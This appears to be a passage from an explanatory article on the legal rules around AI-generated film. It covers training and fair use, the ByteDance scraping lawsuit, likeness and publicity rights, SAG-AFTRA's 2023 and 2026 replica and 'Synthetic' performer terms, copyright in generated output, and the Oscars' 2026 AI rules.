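Developers in the United States usually argue that training is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. In a pre-publication version of Part 3 of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training would qualify and some would not. The Office was most sceptical of commercial developers that copy vast collections of protected work to produce material that competes with it, especially if they obtained the collections illegally. A commercial developer that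 trains a generator on films in order to make films fits the first part of that description, though the report does not bind judges.

Ted Entertainment, which operates YouTube channels, and other creators are suing ByteDance, alleging that it took millions of YouTube videos to train its video models. On 2 October 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that ByteDance had got around some of YouTube's technical protections. That allegation concerns how ByteDance obtained the videos, so it might succeed even if the training itself was fair use.

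The ruling only lets the creators try to prove their case. It may also reveal little about Seedance, because MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names a different model, MagicVideo.

A director who only pays to use Seedance is unlikely to be sued over how the model was trained, unless the finished shots copy a protected work. The greater risk is that a cautious distributor will refuse the film or a court will restrict the tool midway through production.

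### Permission to use characters and faces

The Cruise–Pitt clip was a poor example of copyright infringement. Copyright can protect a character such as Darth Vader but not a person's face, and both stars appeared as themselves. If Robinson used green-screen footage of two stuntmen, as Aron Peterson believes, the footage's owner might have had a claim. Otherwise, it is hard to say which studio owned anything on screen.

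Other Seedance clips, such as the fights between Thanos and Superman that Davies mentions, fit the studios' complaint much better. To sell such a film, a filmmaker would need permission from Disney for Thanos and from Warner Bros. for Superman. Changing the characters' names would not help much if audiences still recognised them.

Many US states recognise a separate right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. The rules vary by state and make exceptions for uses such as news, parody and biography. Cruise and Pitt therefore had a stronger objection to the clip than the studios did, though neither actor is known to have sued.

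The studios have also agreed to stricter rules in their contracts with SAG-AFTRA. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told The New York Times that no company bound by those contracts could have produced the clip without Cruise's and Pitt's "specific, informed consent".

### What the actors' contract requires

SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains the rules the union won in 2023. A digital replica is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with technology such as AI. Before using one in new scenes, a producer needs the actor's consent and has to give them a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". If the actor is employed on the film, the consent has to be conspicuous and separately signed or initialled. A producer can't obtain blanket consent for future films. If an actor died without giving consent, the producer generally needs permission from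 the estate or the union.

Producers can make some changes to a filmed performance without asking the performer, including to clothes, timing and sound. This exception would probably cover Jon Erwin's AI-generated costumes. The wording of the casting notice for *Bitcoin* would probably be too vague to cover larger changes on a film under this contract.

Consent also protects actors less when they badly need the job. SAG-AFTRA confirms in an FAQ for members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star like Gal Gadot can insist on keeping AI out of her performance, but an unknown actor with one line may have to accept it.

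SAG-AFTRA members approved a new four-year contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42 per cent of votes in favour, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes. Replicas that a producer makes from a film's ordinary footage now have the same protection as those made by scanning the actor. This closes an important gap, because AI tools can copy a face from a few pictures, without a scan.

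The new contract also sets a minimum price for using a replica of an actor who has not worked on the film. The producer must pay at least the union's daily rate, plus residuals (further payments when a film is reused) wherever a human performance would earn them. Previously the price was entirely negotiable. For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

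The most disputed rules concern AI-generated characters. The contract calls one a "Synthetic" if it passes for a human performer, doesn't resemble an identifiable performer and isn't voiced by a human. Producers agreed not to give a Synthetic a role that a human would otherwise play unless the Synthetic brings "significant additional value". It must also be better for the film than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid.

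TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union had been expected to seek a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, which would have made producers pay as much for a Synthetic as for a union actor. The studios rejected it. Instead, a producer must notify the union and negotiate, and an arbitrator can award damages greater than the human actor's pay. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which he hopes will discourage producers.

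These rules bind only producers who have signed the contract. A lone filmmaker who hasn't signed can generate an entire invented cast without telling the union, so Hollywood studios would find it harder than newcomers to make a fully generated film like *Hell Grind*.

### Who owns a generated film

Even with everyone's permission, a filmmaker may not own the copyright in all of the images. Copyright protects only what a human author created. In January 2025, in the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone did not give users of the tools then available enough control over the output to count as its authors.

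In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, someone who revises a prompt many times and keeps the best result has accepted the tool's interpretation rather than created the picture. The Office had already refused to register an image that the artist Jason Allen said took at least 624 prompts. On this view, the long prompts and many rejected clips behind *Hell Grind* would not by themselves mean that the filmmakers had authored a shot.

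Filmmakers who use AI video could still own much of the film. Copyright can cover a human-written script, recorded performances, music composed by a person, artists' changes to the AI images, and the creative choice and arrangement of shots. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office took this approach to a comic book with AI images, protecting the text and the arrangement but not the individual images.

Selling copies of such a film would therefore probably infringe copyright, but taking a single generated view of a mountain might not. That risk is tolerable for a film that earns its money from tickets, but more serious for a producer who hopes to sell toys and sequels, since a rival might be free to copy the look of a character that came straight from a generator. Because Neill Blomkamp used human concept artists on *Nightborne*, he has a better claim, at least to whatever remains visible of their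 drawings.

The Office also accepts that people keep their rights in their own work when it remains recognisable in the output. This favours hybrid films and video-to-video. Erwin's footage of the actors on the raft in *Young Washington* is protected like any other film footage, but the wide AI shots of the river may have little protection of their own. Anyone who registers a work must identify AI-generated material that is more than trivial, even a studio that would rather not disclose its use of AI.

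### What the Oscars allow

The Academy's rules matter less than copyright because a film can be sold without an Oscar. But they still affect directors who want the industry's respect and studios that use awards for publicity.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its rules on AI in May 2026. Under the previous year's rules, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. For films released in 2026, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and the writing awards to human-authored screenplays. The Academy can also ask filmmakers how they used AI.

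Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, point out that films that use AI, for example in battle scenes, remain eligible for Oscars, though voters may consider how far humans directed the creative work. The acting rule is harder to apply to a performance generated from a dead actor's likeness. Euronews (2026) reports that the Academy declined to say whether a forthcoming AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer would qualify, and promised to judge such films "on a case-by-case basis".

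### One scene with two different faces

Suppose a director uses Seedance to generate two versions of a scene in which a retired burglar escapes across the rooftops of Lisbon. The burglar has an invented face in the first version and the face of a living film star who had no part in the production in the second.

| Who might have to agree | Invented face | Living star's face |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the films that trained the tool | Unsettled in law | Unsettled in law |
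| Owner of an existing character | Nobody, if the burglar is original | Nobody, unless he resembles one of the star's earlier characters |
| The actor | Nobody, unless the face resembles a real person | The star, for this specific use |
| SAG-AFTRA, if the producer has signed its contract | The union must receive notice and can bargain, if the voice is also generated | The star negotiates, with a minimum payment and residuals |
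| The company providing the tool | Its ordinary terms apply | It must accept real faces, which CapCut's filter blocks |

The first version is easier, but the wording of the prompt could change that. If the director asks for one actor's eyes and another's nose, and the resulting face resembles theirs, a producer under the union contract needs both actors' consent. If a human actor voices the burglar, the burglar no longer counts as a Synthetic, and the voice actor needs a contract.

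In the second version, the director needs the star's agreement for an ordinary thriller. The union contract makes an exception for constitutionally protected uses such as satire, parody and biography. Without that agreement, the director might therefore be able to put the star in a sketch mocking the star's films, but not cast the star as a burglar in a thriller. Even with consent, the scene could not earn the star an acting Oscar, because the star didn't perform it.

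If the director films a stunt performer and then replaces the performer's face, the production also needs an agreement with that performer. The production would have a stronger copyright claim, since a human performance would remain visible in the shot.

### Whether a film can avoid these problems

Filmmakers who favour AI can address most concerns about permission by writing original characters, hiring actors who agree to the use of their faces, and choosing models whose developers licensed the training material. Blomkamp, for instance, licensed his performers' faces and voices for *Nightborne*.

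But he made the film with Seedance 2.0, and nobody outside ByteDance knows whose films the company used to train it. Critics think using such a model rewards a company for taking other people's work. Luke Arrigoni, whose company Loti AI sells protection against the misuse of likenesses, told Davies that ByteDance had treated human creativity "as raw material rather than protected work".

Licensed models would meet that criticism, but filmmakers have to check which model they are using. Adobe says it trained its own Firefly models on licensed and public-domain material, yet its Firefly service also offers Seedance. Training a model on a project's own artwork, as the AI studio Asteria does, may not meet it, because such models often start from a general model already trained on far more material than one production could supply.

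A licence from a studio also doesn't necessarily include the consent of the people in its films. Under the 2026 actors' contract, a producer who is paid to let an outside company train a public AI tool on performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including any payment to actors. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes a similar duty to notify the writers' union about scripts. Neither rule gives an individual actor or writer a veto, so a fully licensed model could still be trained on the work of performers who would have refused.
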